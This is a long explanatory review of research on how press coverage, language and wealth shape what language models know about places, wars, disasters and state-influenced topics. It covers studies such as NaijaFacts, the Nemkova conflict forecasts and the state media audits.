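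Another indicator checks whether cities that are close on the map also have similar embeddings. In Llama 3, distance on the map explains 18 percent of the variation in Europe and 8 percent in Africa, but also only 8 percent in North America, so a low figure is hardly a sign of neglect. The last indicator combines the two kinds of distance, each scaled to a small number:

distortion = (1 + distance between embeddings) / (1 + distance on the map)

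This ratio is meant to identify places that a model represents as unusually remote. In every model, the continental average is highest for Europe and lowest for Oceania. But map distances alone would produce that order even if the embeddings hardly differed, because Europe is close to many large cities and Oceania is far from nearly all of them.

Size has helped much less on harder questions. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on lists of facts from Wikipedia and reports the weakest results for African and Asian content in every model family and at every size, although 78 percent of its questions concern North America. In *NaijaFacts*, the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries was roughly 40 to 50 points for the three strongest models, compared with an average of 30 points for all eight models. Better models scored higher on every country, but they improved most on the countries where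 scores were already highest.

Tests of what models know about events and how well they judge claims also show gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) is a set of questions about notable events, drawn from Wikipedia's retrospective pages. According to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), models recalled American events much better than French or Brazilian ones. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it studied judged the truth of statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

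Similar limits appear within one rich country, the United States. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 counties. On non-numerical questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 22.9 percent at 8 billion parameters, 27.5 percent at 14 billion and 27.3 percent at 235 billion. Without web search, no model got more than 12.8 percent of the numerical questions right. Models therefore recall local statistics poorly in general, and they seem to do even worse on places in Africa.

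### Countries that models rarely name

A model can also neglect a country by hardly ever mentioning it. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, called this geographical erasure. They gave models sentence openings such as "I live in" and measured the probability of each of 127 country names as the next words, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A country counts as erased if

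country's true share / model's probability > 3

The true share is the country's share of all the English speakers in the 127 countries. Schwöbel and colleagues used English speakers instead of total population because the models learned mainly from English text. The overall erasure score adds up, over the erased countries only,

true share × ln(true share / model's probability)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 percent of English speakers live in Pakistan and a model gives Pakistan a probability of 1 percent. The ratio is 8, so Pakistan counts as erased and adds 0.08 × ln 8, or about 0.17, to the score. A country with a true share of 0.2 percent and the same ratio would add only 0.004. If the model gave Pakistan 4 percent, the ratio would be 2 and Pakistan would add nothing. GPT-2 actually gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan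 has almost four times as many English speakers.

The researchers tried 955 phrasings on ten models. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, while 105 countries were not erased by any of them. Models with 117 million parameters did about as badly as one with 20 billion.

Schwöbel and colleagues counted country names in the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-NeoX, the largest model they studied. The model's erasure score was 0.46 when they compared its probabilities with each country's share of English speakers, but only 0.08 when they compared them with each country's share of mentions in the corpus. The mentions also scored 0.46 against the shares of English speakers, so the model had closely copied an imbalance in its training text. The researchers describe this as a strong correlation and say they have not shown the cause experimentally. Tokenization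 may also contribute, because GPT-style models split names such as "Uganda" (three tokens) and multiply the tokens' probabilities, which tends to lower the total.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. They adjusted a small subset of the smallest GPT-2 model's weights to reduce the erasure score directly. After five passes through the training prompts, erasure was small even on phrasings and pronouns the model had not trained on, though it fell less for unfamiliar verbs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 5 percent, a modest loss of general ability. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to name Nigeria but did not teach it new facts about the country.

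The measure also depends on a debatable standard. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) explains that, under this standard, if 10 percent of English speakers are Indian, a model should complete "I live in" with "India" 10 percent of the time. A model that accurately predicts English web text could fail this standard, because English speakers in some countries write far less of the web than those in others.

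### Women, minorities and speakers of small languages

Many studies of bias examine how models describe a group, not whether they know facts about it. For example, Schwöbel and colleagues cite a study in which a model was more likely to produce positive text in response to female pronouns than male ones. That result doesn't show whether the model can name a country's women ministers. Schwöbel and colleagues also cite a measure that applies the idea of erasure to gender and race, but it too concerns how models represent groups in generated text.

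*WorldBench*, *NaijaFacts* and *LocalBench* don't break down their results by the gender or ethnicity of the people each question is about. Some of their questions are about women's lives, including maternal deaths and women's share of seats in parliament, and most of the Nigerian answers come from a survey that interviewed women aged 15 to 49. But there are no matching questions about men, so the low scores can't show whether models know less about women.

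Badhe and colleagues report in their survey that models frequently conflate distinct Indigenous histories, but they give no error rate. Tests of what models know can have similar gaps. Gao and colleagues used only English sources for *LocalBench* and acknowledge that this limits its coverage of Indigenous, immigrant and border communities, whose local knowledge may be recorded in Spanish or Native languages.

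The evidence on small languages is much better because *NaijaFacts* asked every question in five languages. These are the average percentages of correct answers across the eight models.

| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Nigerian Pidgin | Asked in Hausa | Asked in Igbo | Asked in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
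| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The models gave worse answers about every country when asked in Yoruba, but they still did better on questions about Britain in Yoruba than on questions about Nigeria in English. Asking the models to answer Nigerian-language questions in English changed their scores by less than 2 points, so their trouble was not in writing the answer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and America when the question changed language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of theirs.

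Training a model on a language does not automatically teach it more facts. N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to Nigerian languages, had about 200,000 training examples in Igbo and still answered only 6 percent of the Igbo questions about Nigeria correctly. These scores measure what speakers of a language can get from a model, which is different from what the model knows about them. Whether language or missing knowledge is the larger obstacle can also depend on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test of everyday African culture in which language was the larger one.

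### Towns with and without a newspaper

The most direct test of the effect of local news coverage would compare what a model knows about towns that have a local newspaper with what it knows about similar towns that don't. No published study appears to have done this. Waldman (2025), in *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, argues that the decline of local news makes AI answers about places worse. Waldman is president of Rebuild Local News, the campaign group behind the data centre study, and relies partly on ChatGPT's opinion, which is weak evidence.

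The local news questions in *LocalBench* can't show whether models know less about counties without a local news outlet, because Gao and colleagues wrote them from articles by 313 local outlets, and a county without an outlet has no articles to turn into questions. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) found that models did better on urban than on rural places when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media, where slang and complicated conversations in cities caused trouble. That study compared urban and rural places without separating those that had a newspaper from those that didn't.

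*LocalBench* includes 6,120 questions from census and other official data, covering 180 counties. Those questions don't depend on a local newspaper, so researchers could use the existing answers to compare counties with and without one. But with closed-book accuracy below 13 percent, there may be too few correct answers to show a difference.

Newspaper closures offer a better way to test whether models know less about places with little press coverage. According to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025), Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 213 American counties without local news in 2025, up from 150 in 2005, and 136 newspapers closed in the latest year. Researchers could take council votes and school budgets from official minutes and ask models about decisions made before and after each closure. They could then compare the change in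 accuracy with the change over the same years in similar counties that kept their paper. Towns often lose papers because they are losing people and money, so researchers would have to match the counties carefully.

In *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, Evans, Guevara Fernández and colleagues made a related comparison for people, using browsing data from millions of Microsoft Edge users. They found little evidence that residents of news deserts visit more low-quality sites.

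### Separating the press from wealth and language

Countries that the press neglects also tend to be poor, with fewer people online and little web text in their languages. Any of these could leave a model with less to learn from. Rich countries produce more government reports, company websites and academic papers as well as more news. Cai and colleagues found that national income predicts how much news coverage a country's disasters receive.

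The audits control for only some of these factors. *NaijaFacts* holds the question and language constant but compares Nigeria with two much richer countries. Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence can't explain the gap, because the US is far more prominent than the UK and the models score the same on both. But both countries may have more than enough text for a model to learn from. Schwöbel and colleagues adjust only for the number of English speakers.

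Moayeri and colleagues compared models' errors with each World Bank figure separately. The correlation was −0.40 with economic output per worker, −0.35 with access to electricity and only −0.14 with population. They concluded that these correlations did little to explain why some countries fare worse. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) examined models' estimates of public opinion rather than facts. The estimates were better for countries with more internet users and higher incomes, but each factor alone explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Since rich countries have more internet users, separate comparisons can't show which factor matters.

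Two results suggest that wealth does not fully explain which places models know less about. France is rich and well connected, yet models recalled its events less well than American ones. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), models answered queries about venues in five American cities, and on average 31.1 percent of the venues they gave did not exist. Invented venues were more common in neighbourhoods with higher household incomes.

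*Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025) found that web search results were less complete in countries with tighter press restrictions, after controlling for income per person, population and search volume. The first page of results gave people in the Middle East and North Africa about 25 percent of the relevant information, compared with about 62 percent in North America. But the study measured search engines rather than language models, and press freedom is only loosely related to how much journalists write.

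Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that disasters are less likely to reach the news on busy days suggests a way to isolate coverage, because the timing has nothing to do with a country's wealth, language or internet access. Researchers could therefore take disasters from a register, ask a model about each one, and compare those from quiet and busy days:

effect of coverage = (recall on quiet days − recall on busy days) / (share covered on quiet days − share covered on busy days)

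Suppose the press covered 12 percent of disasters on quiet days and a model recalled 31 percent of all disasters on those days, while on busy days the figures were 8 percent and 30 percent. Dividing the one-point difference in recall by the four-point difference in coverage would imply that coverage raises the chance of recall by 25 percentage points. But with 2,600 disasters in each group, for a total close to Eisensee and Strömberg's, the standard error on the difference in recall would be about 1.3 points, so the study would need many more events. Disasters that miss the news are also less likely to receive relief, so the study would count any resulting loss of aid agency documents as an effect of coverage.

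Changing the training data would avoid both the confounding and the shortage of events. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to add or remove documents about a fact and then retrain the model. This consistently changed what models learned, although adding documents did not guarantee that a model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. To test the effect of the press, researchers could choose half the places in an open corpus at random, delete the news articles about them, and train otherwise identical models with and without the deletions. Choosing at random would make the two halves similar in wealth, language and population.

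Other sources could hide the effect, since a model might still learn about a flood from Wikipedia after the news articles were removed from its training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) deals with a similar problem in English and Persian. If the Persian text already states a fact, adding it in English may change little, so the study minimises the Persian evidence before measuring what the English text contributes. A press experiment could be run with the other sources left in, to measure how much a model loses without journalism, and again with them removed, to measure how much it can learn from journalism alone.

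## Do language models misjudge wars that the press barely covered?

Language models forecast wars badly, but there is little evidence that they do worse on wars the press neglected. One study that directly compared press coverage with model forecasts found that two models gave the same answer month after month for many countries, including some of the most heavily covered. Tests of what models know about particular airstrikes and disasters provide better evidence that coverage matters.

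### Articles per conflict event

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured coverage of 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. For each country, the study calculates an attention ratio:

attention ratio = average number of articles per month / average number of conflict events per month

The articles come from GDELT, a news database, and the events from ACLED, a register of political violence and protest. The study counts each web address once, because GDELT often lists the same article several times. Myanmar had the lowest ratio, 0.29 articles per event, and Israel the highest, 63.9. Nemkova reports that Israel's ratio was 224 times Myanmar's. Myanmar, Yemen and five African countries had the seven lowest ratios.

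The ratio does not measure how much text a model could have learned from. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but also 266,664 recorded events, so its ratio is only 4.21. Poland and Belarus have two of the four highest ratios because they had almost no conflict events to divide by. If how well models learn a fact depends on how many documents state it, as Kandpal and colleagues found, Ukraine's article total matters more than its ratio.

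Two flaws in the data distort the measured gap in opposite directions. ACLED misses more events in places with little press, which makes the ratios for those places look too high and the gap too small. The article counts cover mostly English, so they miss reporting in Burmese or Hausa and make the gap look too large. Nemkova defends the English count by arguing that models learn mainly from English text.

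### The forecasting task

For each country and month, the models had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130 percent of the recent baseline, based on the previous two weeks of data. Nemkova calls this escalation. If people had been dying at a rate of 100 a month, for example, more than 130 deaths would count as escalation. The test covered the latest 30 months for each country, or 660 cases, and violence escalated in 132 of them.

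The study scores forecasts with three measures:

precision = correct yes answers / all yes answers

recall = correct yes answers / all escalations

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the seven least covered countries, violence escalated in 53 of 210 cases. A forecaster who always predicted escalation would catch all 53, so recall would be 1 and precision would be 53/210, or 0.252. F1 would then be 2 × 0.252 × 1 / 1.252, or 0.403.

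The F1 score of a baseline that always answers yes depends only on how often violence escalates. In the four most covered countries, violence escalated in 5 of 120 cases, so this baseline scores 0.080. F1 is therefore useful only for comparing forecasters on the same group of countries, and can't show whether a model forecasts one group better than another.

Nemkova first tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o with only the country's name and the dates. A second test added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months. For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns numbers into a probability. It used eleven features of the period just before each forecast, such as total deaths, the number of events and whether violence was rising, but not the country's name. These are the F1 scores.

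| Forecaster | Up to 2 articles per event (210 cases) | 2 to 10 articles (330 cases) | Over 10 articles (120 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, event counts added | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
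| GPT-4o, event counts added | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, so it scored the same there as a baseline that always predicts escalation. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the most covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that neglected populations therefore get a different kind of AI as well as a less accurate one.

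### Does coverage explain the answers?

The country results in the study's appendix make it hard to blame the models' misjudgments on press coverage. We can calculate how many times a model answered yes from its precision and recall, which gives these counts for six countries.

| Country | Articles per event | Months with escalation, out of 30 | Llama's yes answers | GPT-4o's yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
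| Myanmar | 0.29 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 12.12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Israel | 63.9 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Llama predicted escalation every month for Israel and Ukraine, as it did for Myanmar. It also did so for Haiti, Mali, Sudan and Palestine, but never for Poland, Belarus, Mexico, Colombia or Lebanon. A simpler explanation than press coverage is that Llama predicted escalation for countries it associated with continuing war.

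GPT-4o fits Nemkova's account better. It answered yes in 145 of the 210 cases from the least covered countries and in none of the 120 from the most covered. But 60 of those 120 cases come from Poland and Belarus, where violence never escalated. The most covered group had only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, so one correct yes would have raised GPT-4o's recall there from 0 to 20 percent. It also answered no every month for Ethiopia, which has a middling ratio, and missed all 11 escalations there.

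The comparison favors the regression, which learned from 968 earlier cases and had recent death counts, including the two-week baseline that defines an escalation. The language models had only a name and some dates. Both models date from 2024, while the test ran until February 2026, so their training data could not have covered nearly half the test months. An expert on Myanmar who had seen no news for a year would probably also give the same answer for every month, and always answering yes scores a higher F1 than answering yes or no at random. So the test itself partly produced the uniform answers that Nemkova interprets as a failure to forecast.

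Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't show that coverage caused the answers, because nobody outside the companies can see what the models learned from. Thin ACLED records might instead make neglected wars harder to forecast. Nemkova responds that the regression used the same records and still scored 0.400 in the least covered countries. This shows that recent deaths carry some information about the coming month, but it doesn't show that a country's name does.

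Even the regression did only slightly better than chance in the least covered countries. Of its 117 yes predictions there, 34 (29 percent) were right, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

### What happened when the models got event counts

Adding event counts lowered most of the scores. Llama's overall score fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. Nemkova concludes that the problem is how models interpret the data, and that giving them more information with the question can't fix it.

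But the models received very little information. The three monthly totals counted events, while the question was about deaths, and the totals ended before the period used for the baseline. If a country had 200, 210 and 190 events in three successive months, the answer would still depend on whether the latest baseline was five deaths or 500, which the totals don't show. The paper concedes that death counts or a different format might have helped, and explains that event counts are usually available sooner. It also argues that the regression's success shows the fault is in the models, but the regression had the figures the models lacked.

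Llama's behaviour also changed in a way that the drop in F1 doesn't show. In the least covered countries, it went from 210 yes answers to 70, of which 21 were right. Its precision rose from 25 to 30 percent, slightly above the regression's, while its recall fell from 100 to 40 percent. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 61 percent, so its performance did not simply deteriorate, though a forecaster who always answered no would have been right 75 percent of the time. In the middle group, Llama did get worse, because its precision fell below the rate at which violence escalated.

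In Myanmar, the least covered country, event counts helped both models. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.182 to 0.750, and it answered yes five times and caught all three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, both models missed all seven escalations. With so few escalations in each country, neither result is strong evidence by itself.

A workshop abstract of the same study, *Invisible Conflicts*, gives different figures. Recall is 0.918 for the least covered countries and 0.231 for the most covered. With event counts, F1 is 0.329 for Llama and 0.211 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.344 for always answering yes. The abstract probably describes all 1,628 country-months, which the longer paper ran the models on before keeping only the 660 test cases. The conclusions are the same, but the completely uniform answers appear only in the smaller set.

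### Forecasts with fuller evidence

A companion study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave the same two models much more information. It used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Each prompt contained 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators, ratings of source quality and the forecasts of two machine-learning programs. The models predicted whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed 130 percent of the two-week baseline.

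Even with good evidence, Llama scored 0.278 and GPT-4o 0.028. Violence escalated in 21 percent of cases, so always answering yes would have scored higher, at about 0.35. This supports Nemkova's claim that these models make poor use of numbers, but not the claim that they hold fixed views about neglected wars. GPT-4o had answered yes every month for Myanmar and Sudan when it saw only a name and dates, but with the evidence it caught just one of 65 escalations.

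Ukraine and Myanmar were also among Llama's weakest countries, at 0.167 and 0.000, although Ukraine has a huge amount of coverage and Myanmar has little. Their scores rose to 0.500 and 0.353 when the researchers made the model diagnose why it was uncertain and then follow a matching instruction, such as comparing the sources or giving more weight to recent evidence. A randomly chosen instruction produced most of the same gain. The method made almost no difference in 12 other countries, so it probably won't work everywhere. But for two of the five countries, instructions given with the question fixed much of the weakness that the first study had called irreparable.

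An earlier study appears to show that extra information improves language models' forecasts less for African countries. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 to forecast monthly deaths in five countries, with and without news summaries and recent death counts. With the added information, GPT-4's average error fell from 218 to 94 deaths for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but it did not fall for Ethiopia, Sudan or Somalia. However, the published tables look unreliable. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical with and without the added information, and its results for Israel with the information match Llama-2's results without it to four decimal places.

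Newer models forecast somewhat better in general. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search. On questions drawn from data series, the agent scored 62.7 and a method using only past frequencies scored 58.3, on a scale where a coin flip scores 50. Those questions include ACLED conflict counts, but the average also covers share prices and economic statistics, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent forecasts wars.

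Models can also be less accurate about one war than another when they are given descriptions of the events. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave small models ACLED's written descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to label each one as a battle, a protest, a riot or another type. Llama 3.2 labelled 78.5 percent correctly for Nigeria and 68.8 percent for Cameroon, and three other general models also did better on Nigeria. Two models that the researchers had trained on 81,104 African events scored between 94 and 97 percent for both countries. The task requires no memory of the events, and the Cameroonian descriptions may be harder to classify.

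### Death tolls in four languages

Forecasting is a poor test of knowledge, since even a well-informed person can't know next month's death toll. Asking a model about past attacks tests its knowledge more directly.

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 100 airstrikes from the Uppsala conflict register, 50 by Israel on Palestinians and 50 by Turkey on Kurds. For each strike, they gave the date and place and asked 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack. The model's estimated death tolls were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

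GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, in the attackers' languages. It gave 50 such replies in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Several Turkish replies described the killing of 13 Turkish citizens in a cave by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, instead of an airstrike.

The researchers then searched a news archive for reports on the same strikes. For 49 of the 50 Turkish strikes, they found no Turkish article that gave a death toll. They suggest that this lack of reporting led the model to deny strikes or substitute other events. Among studies of conflict, this one comes closest to tracing a model's failure to missing news coverage. However, the archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so they couldn't compare coverage within either pair of languages.

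The explanation is different for Gaza, where Arabic newspapers' death tolls agreed with the register but GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The model probably mixed up individual strikes with deadlier ones or with running totals. The lower Hebrew figures may have been closer to the truth, so the 34 percent gap shouldn't be read as the size of an error in Hebrew.

The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern. The estimated death tolls were lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, although Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found the same tendency. Every strike in the sample had some press coverage, since the register relies largely on international news reports.

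### What models know about individual disasters

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, provide the best evidence that coverage affects what a model knows about particular events. They scored ten open models on 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024, such as the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut. The score combined whether the model linked a description to the right place, whether it assigned a higher probability to the true account than to an altered one, and how many factual questions it answered correctly.

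For two OLMo-2 language models, whose training data is public, they also counted how often the corpus mentioned each disaster. Disasters with more mentions had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. Mentions are a better measure than articles per event because they come from the text the models learned from. However, the study did not alter the training data, so the size or fame of a disaster could account for part of the link. All 43 disasters were also prominent enough for somebody to publish labelled images of them, so the sample contains nothing as obscure as the Toreki flood.

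Chen and colleagues then tested whether such knowledge affects how models interpret satellite and aerial pictures. They showed 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, pictures from before and after each disaster and asked whether any buildings were damaged, changing only the place name in the question.

| Place named in the question | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
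|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place where the disaster happened | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming a place with no famous disaster made 26 of the 27 models less likely to report real damage. A relief worker who sends a picture of flooded houses and mentions Toreki could therefore get a worse answer than one who sends the picture alone. The test only approximates that case, because the obscure names did not belong to the places in the pictures.

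The effect also appeared in simulated rescue decisions, where the models had one team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of a place where a famous disaster happened and the damaged site had an unremarkable name than when the names were swapped.

Chen and colleagues also used four disasters from 2025 and 2026, testing each model only on those it failed to recognise. Naming these places didn't lead the open models to report damage that wasn't there, but attaching the names of well-known disasters to the same pictures raised their false alarm rate from 5.9 to 23.7 percent. The models probably didn't recognise the four disasters because they are so recent. The result therefore shows how models respond to unfamiliar disasters, but not that thin press coverage made them unfamiliar.

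In an experiment that resembles Nemkova's forecasts, models looked at 204 pictures of residential areas with no visible damage, guessed the country, and in a separate request reported any damage. When open models wrongly placed a picture from a peaceful country in one with recent armed conflict, they chose Ukraine, whose war the press covered heavily, 58 percent of the time, even for pictures of Canada and North Korea. They reported damage in 19.3 percent of the pictures from peaceful countries that they placed in conflict zones, and in 6.9 percent of those that they placed elsewhere.

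### Volunteers in Sudan

Aid volunteers surveyed in Sudan, where the press has covered the war thinly, had mixed views of what language models know about it. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 89 members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network that delivers food and medical aid. More than half used generative AI in this work. About 49 percent agreed that it understands local words, places and context in Sudan, and 42 percent agreed that its information is usually accurate. The survey spread through personal contacts, so it doesn't represent the whole network, and it recorded opinions without testing the AI's answers.

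The researchers also interviewed 15 volunteers. One said that the cost of a project can change within a week because prices and exchange rates move so quickly. Another, who works on health projects, bases new ones on volunteers' reports rather than on a chatbot, because "AI does not know the actual situation". Ali and colleagues note that some of the information these volunteers need may not exist in any document, because conditions change faster than anyone can write them down.

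## How does missing information differ from slanted information?

Slanted articles are in a training corpus, so researchers can count them and test how they change a model's answers, but an omission leaves no such trace. A model can also learn facts from a slanted report. Even a government newspaper that praised the rescue effort in Toreki would give the date and place of the flood. The best-documented influence of the press on language models is slant from state-controlled media. Governments that control the press also delete articles and deter people from writing others, but researchers know much less about how that affects models.

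### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced the Chinese government's wording from newspapers to chatbots. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts that the central government had ordered papers to run. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

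They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. A program cut every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = sequences in both documents / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

If two documents have 500 sequences each and share 100 of them, they score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did.

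About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording reached the corpus through other websites.

Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison overstates the difference because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

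Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether these companies' models had memorised the official wording. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the original. GPT and Claude models closely reproduced the endings of between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A model might guess the stock expressions common in official language without having seen the article, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

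### From the training data to the answers

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They gave one version scripted news, another unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled papers, and a third ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained all the versions in the same way, in English, to answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received no extra Chinese text.

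After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 percent of the time. The unscripted news and the web pages had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

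The experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The scripted articles came last in the model's pretraining, and later documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words.

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, so a commercial model that learned from state media should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into the same language to hide which was which. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions. When a language model judged instead, the figure for questions about China was 84 percent for GPT-4o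 and 88 percent for Claude Opus 3. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their own country even without government control, and a comparison of 37 countries helps to test this. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that local media probably supply much of the text in it. They asked language models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the freest countries, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so. If patriotism were the explanation, answers in the national language should have been more favourable there too. The result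 is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways.

### The rerun on newer models

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that peer review of the researchers' paper took almost a year and a half. Companies had retired most of the models in it by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones.

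*Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also held. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases from memory. However, the newer models could write four times as much as the older ones and had instructions to output only the continuation, so the changed test may explain some of the increase.

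Comparing a model's answers in two languages is not a reliable test for slant when the model is slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English answers in only 59 percent of comparisons, but its English answers also call China's legal system fundamentally fair and just. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and finds that DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages.

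Refusals cause a different problem, because the scoring either counts them as slant or leaves them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the questions in *Model Audit* in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent. In the original method, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so it counted as a less favourable answer. The rerun drops every question a model refused in either language.

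### Why these tests miss a suppressed story

Each of these tests needs existing text. The search of CulturaX needs an article to match, the memorisation test needs the first half of a phrase, and the extra pretraining needs documents to add. If censors deleted the only report of a protest before a crawler reached it, none of the tests could detect that it was missing. Waight and colleagues describe censorship as the counterpart of scripted news because it removes critical content from the data, but they measured only the text that the state had added.

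Deletions can also distort match rates, which are used to measure added text. Suppose 100 web pages mention a politician, and 20 copy official scripts, 20 are critical and 60 are neutral, so the match rate is 20 percent. If censors delete the critical pages, 20 of the remaining 80 match, and the rate rises to 25 percent. Adding seven scripted pages instead would have raised it about as much. The high match rates for political leaders in CulturaX could therefore come partly from missing criticism, and the match rate alone can't show how much.

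The same ambiguity affects the comparisons of answers. A model might be favourable because its corpus contains a lot of praise or because it contains little criticism. The pretraining experiment shows that adding praise is enough to make a model more favourable. Testing the other explanation would require removing critical articles from a corpus and retraining a model, which Waight and colleagues did not do.

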